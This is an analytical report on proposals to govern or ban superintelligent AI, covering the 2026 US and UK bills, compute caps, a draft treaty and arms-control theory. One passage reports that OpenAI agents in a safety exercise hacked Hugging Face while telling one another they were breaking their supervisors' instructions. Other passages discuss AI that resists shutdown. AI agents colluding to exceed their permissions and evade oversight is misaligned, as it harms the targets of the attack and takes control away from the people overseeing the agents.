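At the November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. He said at one point that this applied to any military decision and at another that it applied only to major operations, which would exclude many decisions. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because an officer who approves every target the software suggests within a few seconds would still formally count as taking part in the decision.

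### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to negotiate a common framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures and testing approaches, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not afford to apply the rules. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework within a year, with credible independent oversight.

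Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol almost that fast, two years after the Vienna Convention, but they already had that convention to build on, and the largest maker of CFCs had come to support limits. A year might be enough for a framework convention with general duties and a reporting system, but it looks too short for an inspectorate, especially one that the United States opposes. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to begin.

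The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to agree to its principles to gain access to markets, which would put pressure on them without waiting for a treaty. Like Trager's scheme, this would use trade as the incentive, but signing a set of principles is far easier than passing an audit.

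When asked, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She wanted the terms of sale to include this power. A small country could enforce such a contract only if the company valued its business or larger buyers demanded the same terms. The switch would also work only on models that Barbados had bought, and the agent that hacked the bank might be running in another country.

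## Artificial intelligence: proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Some campaigners want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. They think no company can supply the evidence of safety that Altman called for at the Security Council. If they are right, a regulator would have no version it could license as safe.

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told the British parliament in September 2026 that no company, government or individual "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

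One argument for banning superintelligence, even if a strict regulator would be expected to refuse every application, is that regulators make mistakes. If their tests wrongly pass one unsafe system in a hundred, and companies submit fifty unsafe systems over the years, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. A drug regulator can withdraw a harmful medicine, but nobody may be able to withdraw an AI system that resists being switched off.

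The danger could also arise before a company asks permission to release anything. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were still in a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that there were more than a thousand agents and that they acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

The case for a permanent ban is weaker if engineers can learn to control each generation of AI by working on the one before, because a ban would stop them from learning. Someone who is unsure whether engineers can do this might still support a temporary ban, such as the one proposed in the best-known appeal.

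### The October 2025 statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. The companies did not pause. In October 2025 the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI.

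The *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a March 2026 bill from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes both appeals. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The statement therefore proposes a moratorium with no end date. It does not name anyone to judge whether the conditions have been met. The UN's scientific panel could perhaps report on whether there is a scientific consensus, but a few determined dissenters might be enough to prevent one. Public support is harder to judge, because a system built in California could affect people in India or Nigeria, and the statement does not specify whose support would count. The 2019 proposal on gene-edited children was more practical, since it listed steps that a country could take and others could check.

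### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two leading American progressives, published the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a ban with a safety regime.

| Part of the bill | What it would do | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Forbid anyone to develop or deploy it, permanently | Prohibition |
| "Precursor" traits | Forbid systems that show any one of six listed abilities | Prohibition |
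| Other advanced AI, at first | Stop development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules | Moratorium |
| Other advanced AI, later | Require companies to submit plans before development and get approval before release | Safety regime |

The new department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command. It would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

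The length of the pause would depend heavily on who ran the department. A president who opposed regulation could end it early by issuing weak rules, while one who wanted AI stopped could prolong it by taking years to write the rules.

A person who violated the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare with the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government could dissolve a company that violated it, a punishment called the "corporate death penalty". *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the American libertarian magazine Reason, objects that these penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

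### Whether the bill covers current models

The sponsors' summary of 3 September defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. When the bill appeared, its definition required a system to exceed human cognitive ability, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). A system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity would also count.

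Dropping "match" matters because a model that writes, translates and programs about as well as a professional could arguably have met the earlier definition. The later definition is still vague, since a court would have to decide whether a system must beat an average person or the best expert, and in how many fields. A company could defend a current model by pointing to ordinary tasks at which it still fails.

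It would have much more trouble with the list of precursors. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they include a system's capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. According to Reason, the list also covers hacking and the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and any one of these traits would make a system illegal.

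Reason points out that the sponsors themselves said in September that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, provided some independent evidence on the second point in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. People could argue over whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but the bill also covers systems that automate the research.

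The superintelligence definition alone probably leaves today's models legal, but the precursor clause very likely bans some of them. It would also forbid possession, so anyone who had downloaded a free model that can deceive people could be breaking the law. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs. The bill would not pause simpler systems, but voters who hear "a ban on superintelligence" might not expect it to outlaw products they already use.

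One reason to draw the line this early is that, as with mirror life, a rule that applied only at the last step would leave no room for error. The sponsors could argue this openly, but they would then have to defend banning useful systems now. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. He thinks it might attract Republicans.

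### Supporters and opponents in Washington

Some employees of AI companies have endorsed the full bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

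Cappelletti thinks the bill is very unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Since he uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, he may see a ban on it as a ban on the whole industry.

### The British bill

Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drew up, on 8 September. The published draft defines superintelligence by its power over the state instead of its intelligence. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage national security by subverting or neutralising the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police.

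This is closer to what people fear, and it avoids disputes about whether a machine is cleverer than a professor. But nobody could safely test whether a system can defeat an army. ControlAI's draft therefore relies on three kinds of precursor:

- *Resources.* Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it, how much they use and for what purpose, and to report suspected offences.
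- *Skills.* Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technologies without meaningful human direction.
- *Accelerants.* It would be a crime to work intentionally on automating AI research.

Suppose a London company trains a model to find security flaws so that banks can fix them, and the model becomes much better at breaking into computers by itself. Under the draft, the company would be presumed to have created a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that it had ignored the risk when a reasonable person would not have. The company's intention to help banks would not by itself be a defence.

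A court could jail individuals for life and fine companies up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. It would also normally order the model destroyed. The draft focuses on new improvements, so it threatens existing models less than the American bill does, but it could stop the next version of many of them.

*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. The government refused, though it was open to narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Sobel says that more than 125 parliamentarians have backed ControlAI's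 broader call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

On 18 November a committee of MPs published a plan that is closer to a safety regime. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British regulation, including no "power to stop", no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no controls on training. A regulator with such powers could halt a particular project without Parliament first having to define superintelligence.

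British supporters of a ban have a precedent in embryo research. In a House of Lords debate in January (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a speaker recalled that Baroness Warnock's committee had proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos long before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. The rule is a good example of an early ban, but it works partly because days are easy to count. Intelligence has no comparable unit, so several proposals limit computing power instead.

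### Counting computing power

Developers train the most capable models on many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for the leading models grew by a factor of 1.5 billion in fourteen years. Large data centres are hard to hide, and because only a few companies make the chips, inspectors could track each chip from the factory to its owner.

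Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their proposed system to taxation. A tax code sets the rate, employers deduct the tax from wages, and auditors later look for cheating. For AI, governments would set a limit on training. Chip sellers would check their customers and record where each chip went, and inspectors would compare those records with what they found in data centres.

Some of the controls would be built into the chips. A chip might stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence, or it might be able to exchange data quickly only with a small, fixed group of other chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that many of these controls are not ready. Companies have already sold millions of chips without them, so for years inspectors would have to rely mainly on records and visits.

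An earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), contains a draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

A more detailed proposal came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt the development of more dangerous AI until it could proceed safely. People could keep using current systems that were safe.

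| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if declared and monitored |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Chips must be registered and kept in monitored facilities |

The H100 is an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. It can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose a developer uses 40 per cent of that capacity. An unregistered group of 16 would manage:

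*16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second*

To reach the limit it would need:

*10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) = 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years*

The two thresholds therefore complement each other, because someone who stays below the registration limit would take years to break the training limit and would probably have better uses for the chips. But with 1,000 hidden chips, the same run would take only 29 days. Some earlier regulatory proposals concentrated on clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of capacity, such a cluster would reach 10²⁴ operations in seven hours.

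The training limit is very low by current standards. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times as much compute as the limit allows, according to Belfield's figures. The treaty would ban training nearly any new general-purpose model that could compete with today's, although perhaps none of them is close to superintelligence. The limit leaves a wide safety margin because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need.

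A low limit is also harder to check from outside. A thousand H100s use between 1 and 2 megawatts, including cooling, and an ordinary factory could easily use as much. Satellites would detect the 5-gigawatt training site that Belfield expected by 2030, but they would probably miss a site with a thousand H100s. The treaty would have to depend on tracing the chips, backed up by inspections of suspicious sites, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protection.

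Scher and colleagues also want to stop research that leads towards superintelligence or that makes the treaty harder to verify, such as research on splitting a training run among thousands of home computers. This part of the plan is the closest to Joy's relinquishment and would be the hardest to enforce, because a mathematician can work out a better training method on paper, without the chips that inspectors can count. Governments could still slow the work considerably by stopping companies from paying large teams to look for such methods.

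If a state pursued a forbidden project, the others could respond with economic pressure and eventually with action to disable it. An attack might be justified if the alternative were extinction, but the bombing of Iran ended inspections at the bombed sites. The coalition's two leading members would also both have nuclear weapons, so the threat of force would be believable against a small country but much less so against either of them.

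### Better algorithms and secret projects

Better training methods would weaken the treaty's limit, as they would Belfield's threshold. Suppose a dangerous system would need 10²⁸ operations with today's methods, 10,000 times the treaty's limit. If the compute required halved every year, someone could build the system legally after about thirteen years, or after a little over eight if it fell by two-thirds every year.

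Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts should revise the limit regularly, lowering it when a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less compute than earlier models needed. Belfield wanted his threshold to rise instead, to spare smaller companies, but a ban has to cover anyone who could build the forbidden system.

Lowering the limit would gradually bring ordinary laboratories into the system. If the limit were 10²² operations, 16 chips could reach it in only 18 days, so inspectors would have to register even smaller groups of chips, which universities and small firms own. The ban on research is meant to delay the need for such a low limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI could make their agreement less effective.

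Secret projects are a more immediate problem. A government could hide chips it already owned, or steal a finished model and try to improve it. This would give it the advantage that the Soviet Union had from Biopreparat while the Americans were complying. Advocates can reply that a secret project would have far fewer chips and researchers than the open industry has now. A slow violator is less dangerous than several companies racing with the best equipment, as long as inspectors find the violator in time.

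### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Opponents of a ban also argue that it would deny people the benefits of more advanced AI. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, ITIF (2026), an American think tank that favours technological innovation, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". It argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower the cost of living.

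Advocates reply that a ban would leave most of these benefits intact. In *Statement* (2026), Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, says that people can build controllable tools that cure diseases, and asks for a halt only to the most dangerous abilities. This is partly right. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less than 10²⁴ operations to train. But some discoveries may need the broad reasoning of larger models, and the draft treaty would prevent companies from training new ones. This loss would grow every year, and if the ban worked, people would not see the harm it had prevented.

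A ban on better hacking ability would also slow the repair of software flaws, because a model that finds them can help the people fixing them as well as attackers. Reynolds made this objection to Joy. It is weaker here because a ban that stopped new models everywhere would slow attackers too, though they could keep using open models they had already downloaded.

Whoever controls the chips would also have a great deal of power. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead the coalition that decides which training is allowed, and other countries might resent this as many resent the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states. Unlike those five states, the treaty's leaders would accept the limits themselves. Advocates also argue that power is already concentrated in a few companies that answer to nobody outside their own countries.

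### Whether the great powers would join

Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. Casar notes that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause unless other countries join it. The bill would impose the pause without waiting for an international ban, but it would direct the United States to seek one and to use export controls in the meantime. An American pause on its own would protect the world only if no other country soon caught up.

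Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. If the first country to build one could use it against its rivals, each government would have a strong reason to cheat on a ban, and Trump would be right to call it a race. If its makers could not control it, the country that built it first would lose along with everyone else, so the United States and China would have a common interest in stopping, much as neither would want to release a mirror bacterium.

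Leaders would have to believe that superintelligence was probably uncontrollable, and think their rivals believed it too, before this affected what they did. A government that believed it might still build superintelligence out of fear that a more confident rival would do so first. Verification would ease that fear, but it could not persuade a leader who expected to win the race.

According to Aguirre's statement, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, adopted a declaration in September that AI must stay under human control. Neither that declaration nor the UN debates that month produced a ban. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants to start with a US-China agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement could create some of the mechanisms that a later ban would need.

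### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent much longer discussing a narrower ban, on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. They have held most of the talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members banned blinding lasers in 1995. In September 2026 ministers at a forum in New York called for negotiations on a binding agreement to begin at the convention's review conference in November.

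On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, the conference agreed to start drafting rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

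Armies had not come to rely on blinding lasers, but they already use drones that can guide themselves to a target when the enemy jams their radio signals. A software change might let a drone that now waits for a person's approval attack without it, and an inspector could not detect the change by looking at the aircraft. Counting chips would not help much either, because the software can run on a small computer inside the drone.

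Many governments therefore favour banning autonomous weapons that people cannot predict or control, and limiting where, when and against which targets armies may use the rest. Even if the experts meet their deadline, governments will still have to adopt the text, in late 2028 or later. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that AI companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. If that forecast is roughly correct, governments would have to agree on a treaty on superintelligence faster than on the one for autonomous weapons.

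## What makes a safety regime or a ban work

Governments agreed to limit CFCs two years after the Vienna Convention, while 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons produced only an agreement to start drafting. Many governments wanted prohibitions in both cases, so a preference for bans over regulation cannot explain the difference. Both bans and safety regimes have succeeded in some cases and failed in others.

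| Case | What the rules forbid | What they allow | How members check | Penalty | Who takes part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Weapons, except in five states | Reactors, enrichment, plutonium separation | Accounts, cameras, inspectors | Security Council sanctions | Nearly all states, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Chemical weapons | Toxic chemicals meant as weapons | Industry, medicine, protection | Declarations and inspections | Loss of votes, referral to the UN | Nearly all states | Declared stocks destroyed, but Syria cheated |
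| Biological weapons | Germs and toxins without a peaceful purpose | Medical and defensive work | No inspectors | Complaint to the Security Council | 189 parties | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Modified crops | First shipments for planting without consent | Whatever the importer approves | Risk assessments and shipping papers | Refusal of the shipment | Over 170 parties, without several big exporters | Separate national decisions, trade disputes |
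| Human cloning and heritable editing | Births, under many national laws | Laboratory research in many countries | National regulators | Prison in some countries | No binding global treaty | No confirmed clone, edited twins in 2018 |
| Mirror life | US federal funding for mirror organisms | Work on mirror molecules | Reports by funded institutions | Loss of funding | One country | No known project to make one |
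| Nanotechnology | Nothing worldwide | Research and sale under national law | Company reports, shared test methods | National penalties | No treaty | Assemblers never built, long-term effects of particles uncertain |
| Aviation | International flights below minimum standards | Certified aircraft, crews and airlines | Audits | Loss of routes | 193 states | About one death per 13 million passengers in 2025 |
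| Ozone layer | Most uses of the listed chemicals | Essential uses, raw material for other products | Company and customs records, air measurements | Trade limits | 198 parties | 99.5 per cent phased out |
| Frontier AI | Nothing worldwide | Whatever national or EU law permits | National tests, EU supervision | EU fines | No global regime | Too early to judge |

The number of members can make a regime look stronger than it is. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. But for 92 of those states it could confirm only that the nuclear material they had declared remained in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It was still assessing whether 61 of them had undeclared nuclear activities, and the other 31 had not brought the Additional Protocol into force.

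### Inspection without exposure

Rival states could often save money by agreeing to arm less, but they seldom do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) blame this on a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their government attack the country they are inspecting.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving out the model's discount for later gains, the first state will keep a deal if:

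*[λ + t(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within a given period, and t is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from getting the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is a cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

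Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. If a secret effort to build the slower weapon has a 10 per cent chance of success, inspectors need to catch at least a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If the chance is 20 per cent for the faster weapon, they need to catch 87.5 per cent. Suppose also that any inspection able to catch more than 60 per cent would reveal how to destroy the inspected country's air defences. The two states could then make a treaty on the slower weapon but not on the faster one. If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon.

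A total ban gives inspectors a clearer line to enforce, but the model implies that it also needs closer monitoring than a limit above zero. A state with no nuclear weapons gains much more by hiding one than a state with a hundred permitted weapons does, so inspectors enforcing a ban have less room to miss violations.

Whether a ban works also depends on what it covers. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production takes a few large plants, while weapons work could take place at many military bases and be mistaken for tests of ordinary explosives. This difference gave the 1946 consultants good reason to concentrate on the plants.

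Coe and Vaynman give Iraq as an example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, because its leaders believed the United States would use what the inspectors saw to overthrow the government. The obstruction helped persuade Washington that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Saddam Hussein may also have obstructed inspectors because he wanted Iran to believe he still had such weapons.

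The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the theory better. Governments limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. But the theory assumes that rivals are willing to bargain. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that one has to ask whether adversaries will negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce an agreement.

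### Telling military from civilian use

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why states control some weapons and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and the economy use it. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, but a closer inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

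They examined 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed over time, which produced 29 cases.

| Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | Cases | Example | What states managed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970 | Limits that did not depend on inspections at first |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear material | Intrusive inspections in some cases |
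| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships | Many limits, with few or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Drones, cyber weapons | Almost no agreements |

Rockets and satellites are the best evidence, because the same two superpowers negotiated over each as the technology changed. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, so the United States wanted inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and a proposed missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos and looked quite different from space rockets. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

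The purposes of spacecraft became harder to identify over time. In the 1960s, American intelligence could identify the purposes of satellites fairly easily, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned weapons, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Relations between the superpowers also worsened during this period, but Vaynman and Volpe point out that the first talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

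Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains the Biological Weapons Convention less convincingly. It places modern biotechnology in the category where agreement should be hardest, yet states agreed on a ban. They count the case as support for the theory because the treaty lacked verification. That makes the theory hard to refute, since both no treaty and a weak treaty would confirm it.

Some researchers expect attempts to control military AI to fail because civilian and military systems look alike and will be used almost everywhere. They suggest regulating how states use such technology instead of whether they own it. Governments could then respond only after the damage was done, which might be acceptable for a hacked bank but not for an engineered pandemic.

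Their forecast applies most directly to agreements that ban military uses but not civilian ones. It applies less directly to a limit on the size of AI training runs, because inspectors would not need to know whether an army or a hospital had ordered the run. The 1946 plan avoided questions of intention in the same way. Governments would still worry about letting foreigners into data centres that hold commercial and military secrets.

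### Making it pay to join and obey

No world government can make a state join a treaty or obey it. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2005) that a treaty must therefore change what is in each state's interest.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require them to change their behaviour substantially, all at once. Negotiators can easily meet one of these requirements by sacrificing another. Nearly every state joined the 1992 climate convention and all of them complied, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol did require cuts, and the United States stayed out. Canada joined, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above its target.

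The Kyoto Protocol's main penalty shows how a punishment can fail. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the next limit needed that country's consent, so the country could ask for a generous one and cancel out the penalty.

Retaliation under world trade rules can work better. After the United States imposed steel tariffs in 2002 and lost the legal case, the European Union prepared tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

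The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, which made joining more attractive as membership grew. Suppose a country saves $50 million a year by staying outside the ban, but loses $1 million in exports for every member that refuses its refrigerators. It is better off outside when there are 30 members, but not when there are 60. Once it joins, the countries still outside lose exports to it as well, so they have more reason to join. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this as a tipping point. The threat to restrict trade was believable because the restrictions also benefited members by keeping CFC factories from moving to non-member countries.

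Money for poorer countries helped too, but Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that payments only shift the enforcement problem, because someone then has to make sure that the rich countries keep paying.

Port access can work in a similar way. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, an Institute of Directors commentary by Barrett and others, gives the example of a convention on pollution from ships, under which ports admit only ships that meet certain technical standards. Shipowners want to use as many ports as possible, so each new member puts more pressure on the rest.

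Barrett's theory explains environmental treaties better than it explains disarmament. A government that thinks nuclear weapons ensure its survival will not give them up in exchange for more trade. Nor would a government give up superintelligence for trade if it expected the technology to give it a decisive advantage.

### What the treaty evaluations found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a law professor at York University in Canada, and colleagues published a review of statistical studies of treaties. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies, according to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as the co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

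When the results were converted to a common scale, only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security showed no significant benefit on average.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature linked to better results. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific penalty. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman also found signs that treaties negotiated by fewer countries had larger effects.

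These findings support Barrett, but they do not show that inspectors are useless. The average includes human-rights committees, which mostly read governments' reports, so it is a poor guide to what chemical weapons inspectors achieve. The review also left out treaties between two countries, including much of the nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow.

A treaty's effect is also hard to measure because states choose which treaties to join. If governments commit only to what they already intended to do, a treaty may look effective without changing anything. If it is mainly countries with serious problems that sign, a useful treaty may look harmful. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accept that this bias exists but argue that a treaty can both attract willing states and constrain them afterwards.

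Enforcement clauses have the same problem, because states may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. Trade treaties worked with or without such clauses, perhaps because members can withdraw benefits from one another. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts this exchange of benefits with disarmament, where every state has an interest in whether a single country keeps its promise, so independent inspection matters more.

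Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. Their evidence covers 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, too few to support so strong a conclusion. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes an AI or biotechnology treaty without penalties.

### A simple model of expected harm

A rough formula brings together coverage, effectiveness and lost benefits:

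*Expected harm = H(1 − ce) + F*

H is the harm without any rules, c is coverage, and e is the share of the risk that the rules remove where they apply. F is the benefit people lose because of the rules. The numbers below are hypothetical.

| Regime | H | c | e | F | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety regime | 100 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5 | 100(1 − 0.45) + 5 = 60 |
| Ban | 100 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 20 | 100(1 − 0.57) + 20 = 63 |

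The safety regime does slightly better, even though the ban removes more of the risk, because the ban also gives up more benefits. The ban does better once its coverage passes about 63 per cent, or at 60 per cent coverage if H rises above 125 and nothing else changes.

Lost benefits (F) can matter just as much. If F were only 5, as might be true for something nobody needs, the ban's total would fall to 48. Mirror bacteria may be such a case. For a technology with many valuable uses, F could be far above 20, and a ban would need much better coverage to be justified.

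In practice the numbers affect one another. States that would lose a lot under a ban have a reason to stay out, which lowers coverage. Dangerous work may also move to countries without rules or, as with Biopreparat, into secret programmes. Using the formula for a real decision would therefore mean estimating what c would be once states had reacted to the rules.

### When one violator is enough

The formula also assumes that removing half of the dangerous activity removes half of the harm. That assumption is wrong if a single violator can cause the whole catastrophe, as Reynolds's objection to imperfect bans implies.

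Suppose 20 laboratories are working on a lethal germ that spreads by itself, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of releasing it. A ban closes 12 of them and leaves 8. The chance of at least one release is then:

*1 − 0.5⁸ = 0.996, or 99.6 per cent*

Without the ban, the chance of disaster was almost exactly 100 per cent. The ban has stopped 60 per cent of the work but barely reduced the risk. Closing 19 of the 20 would still leave a 50 per cent chance of disaster, so most of the benefit comes from stopping the last few.

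A safety regime would do no better in this case. If it covered 18 of the laboratories and halved the risk at each, the chance of a release would still be about 99.9 per cent.

The result depends on how risky each project is. If each laboratory had a 1 per cent chance of a release, closing 12 of the 20 would reduce the total risk from about 18 per cent to about 8 per cent, close to what the simple formula predicts. Imperfect rules can therefore be very useful against accidents that are unlikely at any one laboratory. Even when each project is very dangerous, slowing those that stay open may give others time to prepare a vaccine or another defence.

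### Clear lines and flexible rules

A rule based on a numerical threshold is easier to enforce than one based on purpose, but people can design around the threshold and new technology can make it obsolete. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses both kinds of rule. Inspectors use its lists of chemicals and tonnage thresholds to decide where to look, and its general purpose criterion extends the ban to unlisted toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons.

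An AI treaty could copy this arrangement. Inspectors would examine projects above a compute limit, and a broader rule would forbid dangerous systems below it. The broader rule would be the weak point, because a dangerous AI system is harder to recognise than a poison gas shell.

Strict rules can still be revised. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examines 647 environmental agreements and finds that those restricting economic activity tend to have more amendments. Trade rules may create groups that push for further commitments. But the link does not prove causation, because the most important agreements may attract both trade restrictions and frequent revision.

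### The influence of industry

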